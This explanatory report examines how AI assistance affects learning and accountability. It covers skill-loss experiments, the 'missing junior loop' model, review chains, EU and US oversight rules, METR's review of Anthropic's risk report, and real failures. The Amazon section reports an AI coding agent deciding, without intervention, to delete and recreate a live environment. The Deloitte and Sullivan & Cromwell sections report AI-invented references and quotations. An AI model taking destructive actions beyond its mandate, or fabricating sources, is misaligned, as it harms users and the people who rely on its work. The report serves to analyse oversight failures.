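The same problem affects comparisons with the group that had no AI. The twelve people in the three high-scoring patterns averaged about 69%, close to the 67% of those without AI. But if these twelve were the stronger half of the AI users, they should be compared with the stronger half of the other group, who presumably scored well above 67%. Even the careful users may therefore have scored lower than they would have without AI. The groups are also tiny, and the highest score in the table comes from two people.

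### Other experiments on learning

Researchers have also found in other settings that people do worse after using AI. Riva and colleagues describe experiments in which 1,222 people solved short arithmetic and reading problems, some with an AI assistant. After about ten minutes, the researchers took the assistant away. The people who lost it then solved fewer problems and gave up more often than people who had never had it, especially if they had used it to get answers instead of hints. Annoyance at losing the assistant may explain part of the drop.

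A field experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students found a similar effect in mathematics. Students with unrestricted access to an AI tutor got 48% higher grades in practice than students without AI, but scored 17% lower in a later exam that none of them could use AI for. A version of the tutor that gave hints and withheld solutions largely avoided this loss. The experiment is better evidence that the kind of help matters than the patterns in Shen and Tamkin's study, because the researchers chose which version each group used.

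In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, people used AI more when asking for help cost them less. Those who asked for help did worse once the AI was no longer available. Participants chose whether to ask, so the weaker ones may have asked more.

Other randomised trials suggest the opposite. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Half could use any AI tool. On a test straight afterwards without AI, the students who were allowed AI for the essay scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, and they also wrote better essays without AI. The students allowed AI had spent less of their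 time writing and more reading and searching.

In a trial with law students, those who used AI early in their work did better than the others when they later worked without it, according to the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, an interview with one of the researchers. Riva and colleagues cite a trial in which 194 physics students learned more in less time from a specially designed AI tutor than from a well-run class.

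Workplace evidence is mixed too. When 5,172 customer-support agents got an AI assistant, the least experienced gained most, and the agents kept part of their improvement during system outages. The assistant's suggestions drew on the best agents' conversations, so newcomers may have learned good phrases and solutions just by using them. The junior patent lawyers had kept no gain on average after three months.

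These results may differ because the participants were learning different things. A student can learn what gene editing is from a clear explanation, and a support agent can copy a good reply. But finding faults in a program takes practice, and an assistant that prevents faults takes away that practice. This would explain why Shen and Tamkin found the largest gap in debugging, but no study has tested the explanation directly. If it is right, AI will help newcomers learn facts about a field faster than it helps them learn to judge work in it.

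The experiments also gave people different instructions. Contractor and Reyes told students that their main task was to learn, and paid them partly for their performance. Only 9% of those who used AI simply had it do the writing. Shen and Tamkin paid participants a flat fee and asked them to work quickly, and half of the AI users they classified used it in a way associated with poor scores. A junior developer with a deadline works under conditions more like those in Shen and Tamkin's experiment.

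### The missing junior loop

Firms may automate the routine work that beginners used to do, rather than have beginners do it with AI. Beginners then no longer gain the experience they would need to check the automated work later. Catalini and colleagues call this the "missing junior loop".

The model treats experience as a stock that grows with study and practice and fades over time. With simpler letters than the paper's, the equation is

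change in S = δ × E^γ × (R + σ × P)^(1 − γ) − d × S

S is the stock of experience. E is time spent in education, R is time on routine work, and P is time practising in simulations. σ measures how realistic the simulations are, and γ measures how much the skill depends on theory rather than practice. Both range from 0 to 1. δ sets how quickly time turns into experience, and d is the share of experience that fades each year.

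The equation multiplies education by practice, so neither can fully replace the other. If someone does no routine work and no simulated practice, the first part of the equation is zero however much they study, and their experience can only fade.

Suppose a skill depends mostly on practice (γ = 0.3) and education stays the same. If everyone keeps to the new routine, experience eventually settles at a new level.

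| What happens to routine work | Experience in the long run, as a share of the old level |
|---|---|
| Halved, with no simulations | 62% |
| Cut by 90%, with no simulations | 20% |
| Cut by 90%, with the freed time spent on simulations half as useful as real work | 66% |
| Cut by 90%, with the freed time spent on simulations as useful as real work | 100% |

The decline is slow. If a tenth of experience fades each year, experience takes about seven years to fall halfway to its new level. A firm that stopped training beginners today would see the savings at once but might not notice a shortage of good reviewers until the 2030s. Catalini and colleagues add that firms still have a reason to stop, because an agent becomes cheaper than a beginner's wage long before anyone needs the expert the beginner would have become. A firm that trains beginners may also lose them to a competitor that didn't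 pay for the training.

The equation leaves out an important source of learning, because time spent checking AI work adds nothing to experience in it. The evidence doesn't support this assumption. Senior patent lawyers improved while working with AI, and participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment caught more silent defects after seeing how their earlier solutions had performed. If people learn from review with feedback, their experience would settle above the level shown in the table. How far above would depend on how often reviewers find out that they were wrong.

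The model is also built on the assumption that every hour of routine work is equally useful. A junior developer probably learns more from the first ten currency bugs than from the next hundred, so a firm might automate much of this work with little harm if junior developers still did the instructive part.

### Are firms hiring fewer beginners?

Catalini and colleagues support their argument with a 2025 study by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, which found falling demand for entry-level workers in occupations exposed to AI. The missing junior loop could explain this decline, but so could several other causes.

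A fall in junior developer jobs could be due to AI or to other economic pressures, because software development is highly exposed to AI and sensitive to those pressures too. Interest rates rose steeply in 2022 and 2023, just as the first popular chatbots arrived, and many technology companies cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. Firms that need to save money often stop recruiting before they dismiss anyone, which hurts beginners most. Comparing juniors with seniors in the same occupation and firm would help separate the causes, as would comparing firms that adopted AI early with similar ones that adopted it late. A firm may also stop hiring beginners because it expects AI to replace them, even if AI isn't doing their work yet.

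Even a decline in junior hiring that AI clearly caused would not prove that the loop exists, because hiring figures measure jobs and the equation is about practice. A firm could hire half as many juniors and train each of them well. Another could hire as many as ever and have them pass every task to an agent, which would shrink the supply of future reviewers without changing the hiring figures. It is also too early to see the final step, a shortage of experienced people, because a developer who would have started work in 2023 would still be fairly junior today.

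The loop is therefore plausible, and there is some evidence for its first step. Whether it leads to the collapse in expertise that Catalini and colleagues fear depends on how much people learn from supervising AI, which nobody has measured over years.

### Do the lost skills matter?

People will no longer need some of the skills they lose. Accounting software took over most manual calculation, and accountants moved to work such as tax strategy. Shen and Tamkin left code writing out of their quiz partly because they expect remembering the exact form of a command to matter less as AI improves. They tested debugging, reading code and understanding concepts because people need these skills to check AI-written code. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* adds that research on earlier technologies gives reason to doubt that tools generally make people less able.

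A stronger version of this reply is that only the combined performance of worker and AI matters. If AI is always available, patients should care how many growths a doctor finds with it. A 2026 analysis of more than three million colonoscopy records, summarised in the HMP Global Learning Network's *AI-Assisted Colonoscopy Linked to Higher Adenoma Detection and Lower Interval CRC*, found higher detection in 2022–2025 than in 2015–2019, and fewer patients developing cancer between examinations. On this view, better care outweighs a fall in unaided skill.

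The analysis has the same weakness as the Polish study, because it compares two periods that differed in other ways, with a pandemic in between. This is as much a reason to discount its result as the Polish one. The argument is sound for colonoscopy, where the doctor still looks at every part of the bowel and uses AI as a second check. It is weaker for someone who supervises an agent, because the supervisor's main contribution is to notice the agent's mistakes. Losing that ability makes the combined result worse even when the AI is working normally.

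Lost skills may also come back. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, argues that of the harms it discusses, deskilling is in principle the simplest to reverse, because people can resume the practice they gave up. It is also the easiest to notice, because people's performance can be compared with how they performed before. Pedersen and colleagues' suggestion that the Polish effect would wear off fits this view.

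How reassuring this is depends on how much warning a firm gets. If an AI supplier fails for a month, experienced developers can probably get back into practice, but a reviewer who has to judge a faulty payment system within hours doesn't have time to. Newcomers who never learned to debug would still need the training the firm skipped, and the people who could have given it may have left by then.

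The most hopeful reply is that AI can replace the teaching it takes away. An assistant can explain a concept at any hour, and Catalini and colleagues expect AI simulations to give learners far more varied practice than they would get by chance at work. In their equation, good simulations would raise both P and σ. The physics and hints-only tutors show that AI designed for teaching can work, and Contractor and Reyes show that an ordinary chatbot can teach people who want to learn.

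But the same chatbot will also do the task for them, and firms mostly buy it for that purpose. Some of Shen and Tamkin's participants said afterwards that they wished they had paid more attention to how Trio worked, and one admitted feeling "lazy". They had finished the task, so without the quiz both they and an employer might have missed what they had failed to learn.

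## Who answers for AI-assisted work?

Shen and Tamkin needed a quiz to discover that some programmers did not understand the code they had just handed in. Firms seldom set quizzes, and instead judge whether someone understood a piece of work from the work itself and from who approved it. Yao (2026) argues in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* that AI has weakened the work itself as evidence, because a polished report no longer reliably shows that its author understood it. Firms then depend more on the approvals, and on what the approvers knew.

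### The chain of accountability

For an important document, a large firm usually divides accountability among five roles.

| Role | Usual task | What the others assume this person knows |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Produces the work | Where each figure came from and why the method suits the question |
| Reviewer | Examines the work before anyone uses it | Whether the method and results are correct |
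| Approving manager | Decides that the firm will rely on it | What the work is for and what an error would cost |
| Risk function | Sets rules for such work and checks that teams follow them | Which tools and methods are safe enough for which uses |
| Auditor | Tests a sample afterwards to see whether the controls worked | Whether the signatures stand for real checks |

This division saves effort because the manager does not have to redo the author's calculations. It works only if each person has the knowledge the others assume they have.

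Suppose an analyst at a small-business lender has to estimate what share of loans default, meaning the borrower stops repaying. The lender has records of 10,000 past loans, but 400 of them lack a date for the last payment. The analyst asks an AI agent to calculate the default rate and write a six-page memo. The agent leaves out the 400 incomplete records, a common way of handling missing data, and finds 192 defaults among the other 9,600, a rate of 2%. But many of the dates are missing because the borrower stopped paying and the account went to a debt collector. Of the 400 excluded loans, 100 defaulted, so the true rate is 2.9%. The agent discloses the exclusion in one line on the last page of the memo.

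The analyst knows lending but does not read code. The analyst checks a few loans in the agent's table against the lender's own system, finds that they match, and sends the memo on, expecting the reviewer to check the statistics. The reviewer, a statistician, recalculates the rate from the table and also gets 2%. The choice of loans looks like a business decision, so the reviewer assumes the analyst made it. The head of lending reads the summary, sees two names on the memo and asks whether anyone has checked the figures. The answer is yes. The risk team confirms that the lender allows this AI tool for internal analysis and that a second person reviewed the memo. A year later, an auditor picks the memo for a sample and finds every required signature.

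All five people did roughly what their jobs required, and none of them decided to leave out the 400 loans. An analyst who built the table by hand would have had to do something about the blank dates, and might have asked a colleague in debt collection what they meant. Before AI, managers also signed spreadsheets they did not fully understand, but somebody had to make each choice to produce the work, so a reviewer could at least ask the author for the reason. Now the author may not know about a choice until the reviewer asks about it. Yao argues that delegated work stays accountable only if someone can explain what they delegated, why the result should count and how others can challenge it.

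Adding reviewers can let more faults through if each reviewer relies on the others. Suppose someone who is the only reviewer of a document would catch a particular fault 40% of the time and miss it 60% of the time. If four reviewers each check as carefully as that and their checks are independent, the fault gets past all of them 13% of the time. If each relies on the others and catches it only 10% of the time, it gets past all of them 66% of the time. LSI's *How AI adoption changes accountability across the organisation* (2025), published by a college that sells courses on managing AI, describes one form of this reliance, the assumption that the final approver "owns" quality.

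### The moral crumple zone

When the default rate turns out to be wrong, the lender will probably look first at the reviewer, whose name is next to the word "checked". In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) coined the term that Passi and Singh use for people who are blamed for failures they could do little to prevent. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the person who is blamed protects the reputation of the automated system and of those who designed and managed it.

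One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained out of the reactor. The control room had no direct indicator of the reactor's water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline. The plant's managers had known for weeks that the pipe where the trouble began kept clogging, but had chosen not to shut the reactor down. They also had staff test valves in a way that saved time and money.

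Elish acknowledges that the operators' actions made the accident worse, but she objects that the blame stopped with them and missed the people who had designed the control room or decided to keep the plant running. Her argument rests on a few famous accidents and the press coverage of them, so it cannot show how often blame is misplaced. But the reviewer at the lender was in a similar position to the operators, because nothing in the table showed that 400 loans were missing.

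In office work, people can also lose control gradually while remaining responsible. LSI describes recruiters who let a model rank candidates "for convenience" and gradually stop challenging the order, so the model's advice becomes policy without anyone deciding that it should. For a similar reason, Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, warns governments against confusing "human presence with human judgment".

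### The case for keeping one person liable

Firms should still hold individuals responsible. If the lender had made one named person answerable for whether the loan data were complete, that person would have had a reason to count the records. An AI system cannot lose its job or its licence, and a customer harmed by a bad decision needs somebody to complain to. Spreading responsibility across many people also suits senior managers, who can then blame the process when something goes wrong.

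Some research supports the idea that liability makes people check AI output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, list accountability for outcomes, workload, training and screen design among the factors that psychologists think influence automation bias. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, assume that people analyse information more critically when they are more accountable for the decision. A registered experiment in India, *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, is testing the idea more directly. Participants forecast demand for a product, while researchers separately vary how far participants trust an AI tool and how accountable they are for its errors. The experiment is due to run until December 2027.

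How well liability works depends on how much the liable person can do. Suppose, as in the earlier example of the contracting paradox, that checking an item costs a reviewer $2 of effort, that 1% of items are wrong, and that a reviewer who does not check catches nothing. The firm now charges the reviewer a penalty for each error that gets through.

| What the reviewer can see | Errors caught by checking | Smallest penalty that makes checking worthwhile | Average penalty per item for a reviewer who always checks |
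|---|---|---|---|
| The work, the data and the steps the AI took | 80% | $250 | $0.50 |
| Only the finished document | 5% | $4,000 | $38 |

With good information, a modest penalty is enough, and careful reviewers rarely incur it. With poor information (the second row), the penalty has to be sixteen times as large and falls mostly on people who did check, which puts them in a moral crumple zone. In these conditions, reviewers would be sensible to refuse the job, demand much higher pay or reject anything they are unsure about.

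Elish's argument and the case for liability therefore conflict less than they seem to. Making a named person responsible gives them a reason to check, provided they can find the error and refuse the work, but it does little about causes of errors that someone else controls. If a manager gives a reviewer forty documents a day, holding the manager responsible for that workload is likely to prevent more errors than punishing the reviewer for missing one.

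### Where AI makes the responsible person harder to find

Workers can get personalised help from AI without telling anyone. The law firm Lewis Silkin notes that employees use generative tools in everyday work, often without their legal or IT teams knowing. Firms have trouble measuring this use because employees who report it may get into trouble. A consultant who drafts a client report in a private chatbot account is still its author and answers for it. But the reviewer doesn't know to look for invented references and can't ask to see what the AI did. If the firm later learns that the chatbot mishandles a certain kind of calculation, it has no list of the other reports that relied on the chatbot. A strict ban may make the problem worse by giving people another reason to hide their AI use.

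AI also lets people take responsibility for work they cannot judge. Many teams hold whoever submits a change responsible for it, whatever tool they used. This rule is sensible when developers submit the kind of code they could have written themselves. It works less well when an accountant uses AI to write a script that applies the right reconciliation rules but lets everyone in the building read the ledger. The accountant is then responsible for a security fault they could not have recognised, while the security team, which would have recognised it, never saw the script. When accountants had to ask a programmer for such a script, the programmer was responsible for its security.

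Faster coordination can also make it unclear who is responsible, because an agent can act across teams that used to have to talk to each other. Suppose a sales manager asks an agent to correct some customer addresses, and the agent edits a table that the finance team uses for invoices, without finance knowing. The manager didn't know that finance used the table, and the team that runs the agent had given it access to both systems. Each of the three could reasonably blame the others. Instead of setting up committees, LSI recommends deciding in advance which individuals are responsible for the result and for the quality of the data, and who can pause the system. The advice is sound, but LSI offers no evidence of how well it works.

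The responsible AI specialists whom firms may hope to rely on in such cases often lack training and support from their organisations. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) found this in a review of 161 studies of industry staff who work on making AI systems fair, safe or transparent. It also found that the work had become more professional and routine. Most of the studies relied on interviews and only two ran controlled experiments, so the findings are largely practitioners' accounts of their own jobs.

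### What the law and professional rules require

The law settles some of these questions for some kinds of work. The table compares three articles of the European Union's AI Act with an American rule for brokerage firms and one for lawyers.

| Rule | Who has the duty | What it requires in the way of competence | What it requires in the way of time | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
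| AI Act, Article 4 | Firms that supply or use AI systems | Measures to support staff's understanding of AI, with no guaranteed level | Nothing specific | Applies, with weaker wording since July 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Firms that supply high-risk systems | A design that lets overseers understand, override and stop the system | Nothing specific | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Firms that use high-risk systems | Overseers with competence, training, authority and support | Nothing specific | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
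| FINRA Rule 3110 | US brokerage firms | Reasonable efforts to confirm that supervisors are qualified | A factor when one supervisor covers several offices | Applies |
| Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 11 | Whoever signs a filing in a US federal civil case | A reasonable inquiry before signing | Depends on the circumstances | Applies |

None of these rules is satisfied by a human who is merely present, but none gives a reviewer a guaranteed amount of time either.

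Most office work, probably including the lender's internal memo, falls outside the AI Act's high-risk class. Systems that score individual people for credit or sort job applications fall inside it. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), human involvement "has no effect" on whether a system counts as high-risk under the European Commission's draft guidelines, so a firm cannot avoid the classification by adding a reviewer.

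Article 4 applies much more widely, but it now requires less than it did. It originally obliged firms to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced this with a duty to "take measures to support" that understanding, on the grounds that the stricter duty burdened firms, particularly small ones. *AI literacy*, guidance from the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, says that firms don't need certificates or an AI officer. It adds that poor understanding of AI can still breach a firm's duty of care, especially if someone is harmed, and advises firms to keep training records.

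The same regulation postponed Articles 14 and 26, originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own EU safety laws. A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

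Once they apply, the two articles, both published on the European Commission's site, will cover much of what a reviewer needs. Under *Article 14*, suppliers must enable overseers to interpret a system's output, disregard or reverse it, and remain aware of automation bias. For some systems that identify people from biometric data, such as their faces, two competent people must normally confirm each match separately before anyone acts on it. *Article 26* requires the firm using a system to give overseers "the necessary support", and a court might decide that this includes enough time. But the article leaves the firm free to organise its own resources, so a firm could assign a well-trained reviewer far too many cases and argue that it had complied.

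Some firms may set an even lower standard. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from an association of privacy professionals, reports that teams asked for proof of human oversight tend to point to an organisational chart. The Act places the explicit duty about automation bias on the supplier, while the firm using the system controls the workload and training that help to cause it. Laux and Ruschemeier see this as a mismatch and argue that the duty should extend to both. Either way, the duty would be hard to enforce, because a single bad approval seldom proves that the reviewer trusted the machine too much. An expert witness might have to check the timestamps of many decisions to see whether reviewers had time to read the cases.

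European data protection law can already treat a decision as automated even when a person formally approves it. The law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, and the EU's highest court interpreted this rule in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that the court asked whether the automated score had been decisive for the loan, even if a bank employee could have decided otherwise. Meeting the AI Act's oversight duties would therefore not prove that a human had made the decision.

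Financial firms had supervision rules long before AI, and Article 26 lets them meet its monitoring duty by following the governance rules they already have. In the United States, FINRA, which oversees brokerage firms, requires each firm to have a system of supervision reasonably designed to keep it within the law, and leaves final responsibility with the firm. FINRA told firms in 2024 that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to other technology. Where a supervisor has to review messages, the firm must record who reviewed them and when, and opening a message does not count as reviewing it. This requirement comes closer to real review than an approval button does, but the record still doesn't show that the reviewer understood the message.

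Lawyers have the most personal duty of the three groups. By signing a filing, a lawyer certifies that its legal arguments have a proper basis, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". A lawyer who files invented cases cannot pass the blame to the AI, or to the junior colleague who used it. The American Bar Association's *Formal Opinion 512* (2024) advises that how much a lawyer must verify depends on the tool and the task. According to official notes on the certification rule, a reasonable inquiry may also depend on how much time the signer had, so a tight deadline can lower the standard. The argument for liability fits lawyers well, because they can look up every cited case and can refuse to sign.

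### How one AI laboratory signed off its own model

AI laboratories also have to decide who can vouch for judgements, such as the judgement that a model is not dangerous. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research and development was very low. The company argued that the model could not yet do the job of its entry-level researchers. But Opus 4.6 had already reached the top of the scale on most of the company's tests of autonomous work. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the judgement therefore rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

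The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 people had put the chance at 30%, they would all have chosen that answer, yet 30% is far from very low for a risk of this kind. METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

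Five of the 16 did not choose the lowest answer at first. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been forecasting something different or had, on reflection, become more pessimistic about the model's abilities. It did not go back to the other 11. METR had no reason to think anyone had applied strong pressure, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. It also thought the wording could have encouraged low answers, since the question appeared in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see".

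Anthropic's report then stated that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, so METR treated the statement as a miscount and expected the company to correct it. As with the lender's memo, uncertainty disappeared as the work moved up the chain. Vague answers from 15 people and no answer from one became a unanimous view, which supported a conclusion of very low risk. A reader of the risk report alone could not have discovered this, but METR did because Anthropic gave it the survey questions and details of the follow-up.

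METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. It said it would probably have disagreed without this outside evidence. It also questioned whether the threshold was right, because AI could speed up progress dramatically without replacing every researcher, for example by running all the experiments while people chose the direction.

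The outside check also had limits. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic could veto publication of the review. However, Anthropic made no redactions and let METR say publicly that a review was under way. METR wants future agreements to drop the veto.

In its next risk report, in August 2026, Anthropic kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low". It had noticeably less conviction in that rating because its best task-based tests were no longer informative, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern Anthropic, had the authority to request an outside review of the report but had not done so, thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

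## How have these gaps led to actual failures?

The lender's memo with 400 missing loans was an invented example, but similar failures have happened at Amazon, a consultancy, a law firm and two AI laboratories. In each case, errors got past checks or limits that should have stopped them. Outsiders know about these failures from company statements, leaked documents and a letter to a court. The law firm's account is fairly complete, but Amazon and the reporters who cover it still disagree about what happened.

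### The agent that deleted its environment

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, has a tool called Cost Explorer that shows customers what they are spending. In mid-December 2025 the tool stopped working in part of mainland China for 13 hours. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make some changes. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the set-up in which the tool ran.

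Two checks should have prevented this. By default, Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts, and AWS normally requires a second person to approve such a change. But employees said Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer using them, with the same permissions, and in this case the engineer did not need anyone else's approval. Amazon said the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". One senior employee said the engineers had let the agent work "without intervention", so Kiro's request for authorisation may have done little to prevent the failure. Even when an engineer reads the request carefully, it is not an independent check, because the same engineer gave the agent the task.

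Amazon blames "user error", specifically a misconfigured role, and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. A person with the same access could indeed have deleted the environment. But Kiro decided to take a live service offline, and an engineer fixing the fault by hand would have had to make that decision themselves and might have hesitated. Amazon also told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it gave no figures.

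The incident was small. It affected one service in one of AWS's 39 regions, and Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. The Financial Times noted that a 15-hour AWS outage in October 2025 was far more severe.

The two sides also disagree about a second incident. Employees told the newspaper that an older assistant, Amazon Q Developer, had been involved in an earlier outage. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson then told the technology news site GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere in Amazon, but the company does not accept that AI was at fault.

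Afterwards, Amazon trained staff and required peer review for access to production, the live systems that customers use. The Stack, another technology news site, pointed out that Amazon had not specified who counts as a peer, or whether the rule covers an agent's access. An agent may inherit its user's permissions, so if a colleague reviews only the engineer's request for access, the agent could still delete something later without a second person seeing the plan.

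### Four outages in a week

*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week in early March 2026. Internal documents obtained by Business Insider and summarised by NDTV describe two of them. On 2 March, customers saw wrong delivery times at checkout. The incident caused about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders, and the documents named the AI assistant Q as one of the causes. On 5 March, customers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts for about six hours, and Amazon lost 6.3 million orders. Someone had released a change to the live site without following the formal documentation and approval process.

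Dave Treadwell, the Amazon senior vice president responsible for the site's infrastructure, told staff that the site's availability had "not been good recently" and devoted part of a weekly meeting to the outages. The Financial Times obtained his email and a briefing note for the meeting. Its account differs from Amazon's public reply on several points.

| Question | Internal documents, as the Financial Times reported them | Amazon's reply |
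|---|---|---|
| Did AI play a part? | "Gen-AI assisted changes" were one factor in a "trend of incidents" since the third quarter of 2025 | Only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools |
| Did AI write the faulty code? | The quoted passages refer to AI-assisted changes, not AI-written code | None of the incidents involved AI-written code |
| Must senior engineers sign off? | Junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes | Amazon introduced no such requirement |
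| What kind of meeting was it? | A "deep dive" into the outages that staff had to attend | A routine weekly operations meeting |

The accounts in the first two rows could both be accurate. The briefing note described a trend over several months, whereas Amazon's response covered a few outages in one week. A change can also be AI-assisted without containing AI-written code, if an engineer asks an agent for advice and then makes the change by hand.

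According to Roytburg, the Financial Times saw two versions of the briefing note, and only the earlier one mentioned AI-assisted changes. Whoever removed the reference may have thought it was wrong or embarrassing. The earlier version also listed among the causes new uses of generative AI "for which best practices and safeguards are not yet fully established", as quoted in The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*.

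The accounts of the sign-off rule are harder to reconcile. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, reports both the newspaper's account, in which Treadwell planned to introduce the rule at the meeting, and Amazon's statement that junior and mid-level engineers do not need senior approval. Managers may have proposed the rule and then dropped it, or the newspaper may have misread the email. Commentators, including The Decoder and Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*, have often repeated the rule as fact, but the public evidence doesn't establish that it ever took effect.

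A different measure is better documented. Treadwell announced a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 systems that directly affect customers. For each change to these systems, engineers had to get reviews from two people, record the change in an approval tool and pass automated reliability checks. Treadwell called this "controlled friction". Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* reports the reset alongside Amazon's denial of the sign-off rule. The two are compatible because the reset applied to critical systems whether or not AI had helped with the change. The reset also fits the causes better than a rule about AI would have. According to an extract from the Business Insider report in Briefly's *Millions of lost orders, website errors, and 'sharp edges'*, some of the failures happened because a requirement for two people to authorise a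 change was missing or someone had bypassed it.

### Advice from an out-of-date page

Amazon says its one AI-related incident happened because an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki page. If both Amazon and the internal documents are right, this was the 2 March incident, the only one of the four that the documents link to an AI tool.

Amazon has not published the advice, but such an error could happen if an agent relied on an outdated page. For example, a page might explain how to restart the service that estimates delivery times, even though the team that runs the service changed the procedure a year ago. An engineer who opened the page might notice the date of the last edit or a comment saying that the instructions no longer worked, but an agent might give the engineer a clear set of steps without those warnings. The engineer is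 the only person who reviews that advice and may not know that there is anything to check. A colleague who later looks at the change sees only work that a competent engineer did by hand.

Amazon also says that the cause of this incident was "unrelated to AI", because its systems had let one engineer's error affect more than it should have. Better limits would have contained the damage whatever the source of the mistake, but the mistake still came from the AI tool. Without the tool, the engineer might have made the same error by reading the page directly, or might have asked someone on the delivery team, who would probably have known about the new procedure.

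AI appears to have had little to do with most of the damage. The 5 March outage accounts for 98% of the 6.42 million orders lost in the two incidents. Amazon says this outage involved neither AI tools nor AI-written code, and that the remedy was an approval process it already had.

After the outages, Amazon updated its internal guidance, and by October its engineering leaders were also warning about how teams measured their use of AI. Earlier in the year, employees had told the Financial Times that the company wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding every week and was tracking adoption closely. In a memo to staff, published in Terkowitz (2026), *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, the leaders called measures such as AI usage and the number of code changes and reviews "deeply flawed". They warned that treating these measures as targets could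 raise costs and make software more complex. But they also said the measures still correlate well with the results that matter, and they urged engineers to use AI in their daily work as soon as possible. The memo is a change of emphasis and doesn't mention the outages.

### Deloitte Australia's report for the government

Unlike an outage, an error in a written report can go unnoticed until somebody looks up a source. In 2025 Deloitte Australia delivered a report worth about A$440,000 to Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations. It assessed the rules and software the government uses to penalise jobseekers who miss their obligations. After the department published the report in July, Christopher Rudge, a University of Sydney academic who knew the field, found references to works that did not exist. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

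The report should have passed through at least two checks, Deloitte's own quality review and the department's reading before it accepted and published the work. Neither caught the false references. Checking that a reference exists takes little expertise, but an orderly list from a large consultancy gives readers little reason to check. The department had even less reason because the original report did not disclose that Deloitte had used AI.

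Deloitte corrected the references, removed the quotation and repaid the last instalment of its fee. In the new version, it disclosed that the team had used a generative AI model for part of the work. Deloitte did not publicly say that AI had caused the errors, although invented references are a typical mistake of language models.

The department said the report's substance and recommendations had not changed, but Rudge argued that readers could not trust the recommendations if the work beneath them was unreliable. The recommendations could still be sound if Deloitte's team reached its conclusions by examining the system and added the references later. But references are supposed to let readers check the conclusions for themselves, and some references in the first version did not.

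### A law firm's two failed checks

Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the most prestigious law firms in the United States, had much stricter rules on AI. On 9 April 2026 it filed an emergency motion in a New York bankruptcy court for liquidators from the British Virgin Islands. The case concerned a business empire called the Prince Group. Nine days later Andrew Dietderich, the partner who leads the firm's restructuring practice, wrote to the judge to apologise for errors in the motion, some of which AI had invented. The firm listed about three dozen errors over three pages, according to ABA Journal's *Elite Wall Street law firm apologizes for error-laden motion created by AI*.

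Bar and Bench's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises to US court for filing errors* mentions incorrect citations, misquoted judges, scrambled references and sentences with duplicated or missing words. Some passages the motion attributed to real cases do not seem to exist.

Dietderich's letter, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI Hallucinations in Filing by a Top Law Firm* (2026), says the firm had rules for using AI and a separate procedure for reviewing citations, whether or not anyone had used AI. Lawyers had to complete two training modules before they could use generative AI, and the firm tracked completion. The firm trained them to "trust nothing and verify everything", and its manual required them to check every citation independently. In this case, someone broke the AI rules, and the citation review then missed the false citations. It also missed other mistakes that appeared to result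 at least partly from human error.

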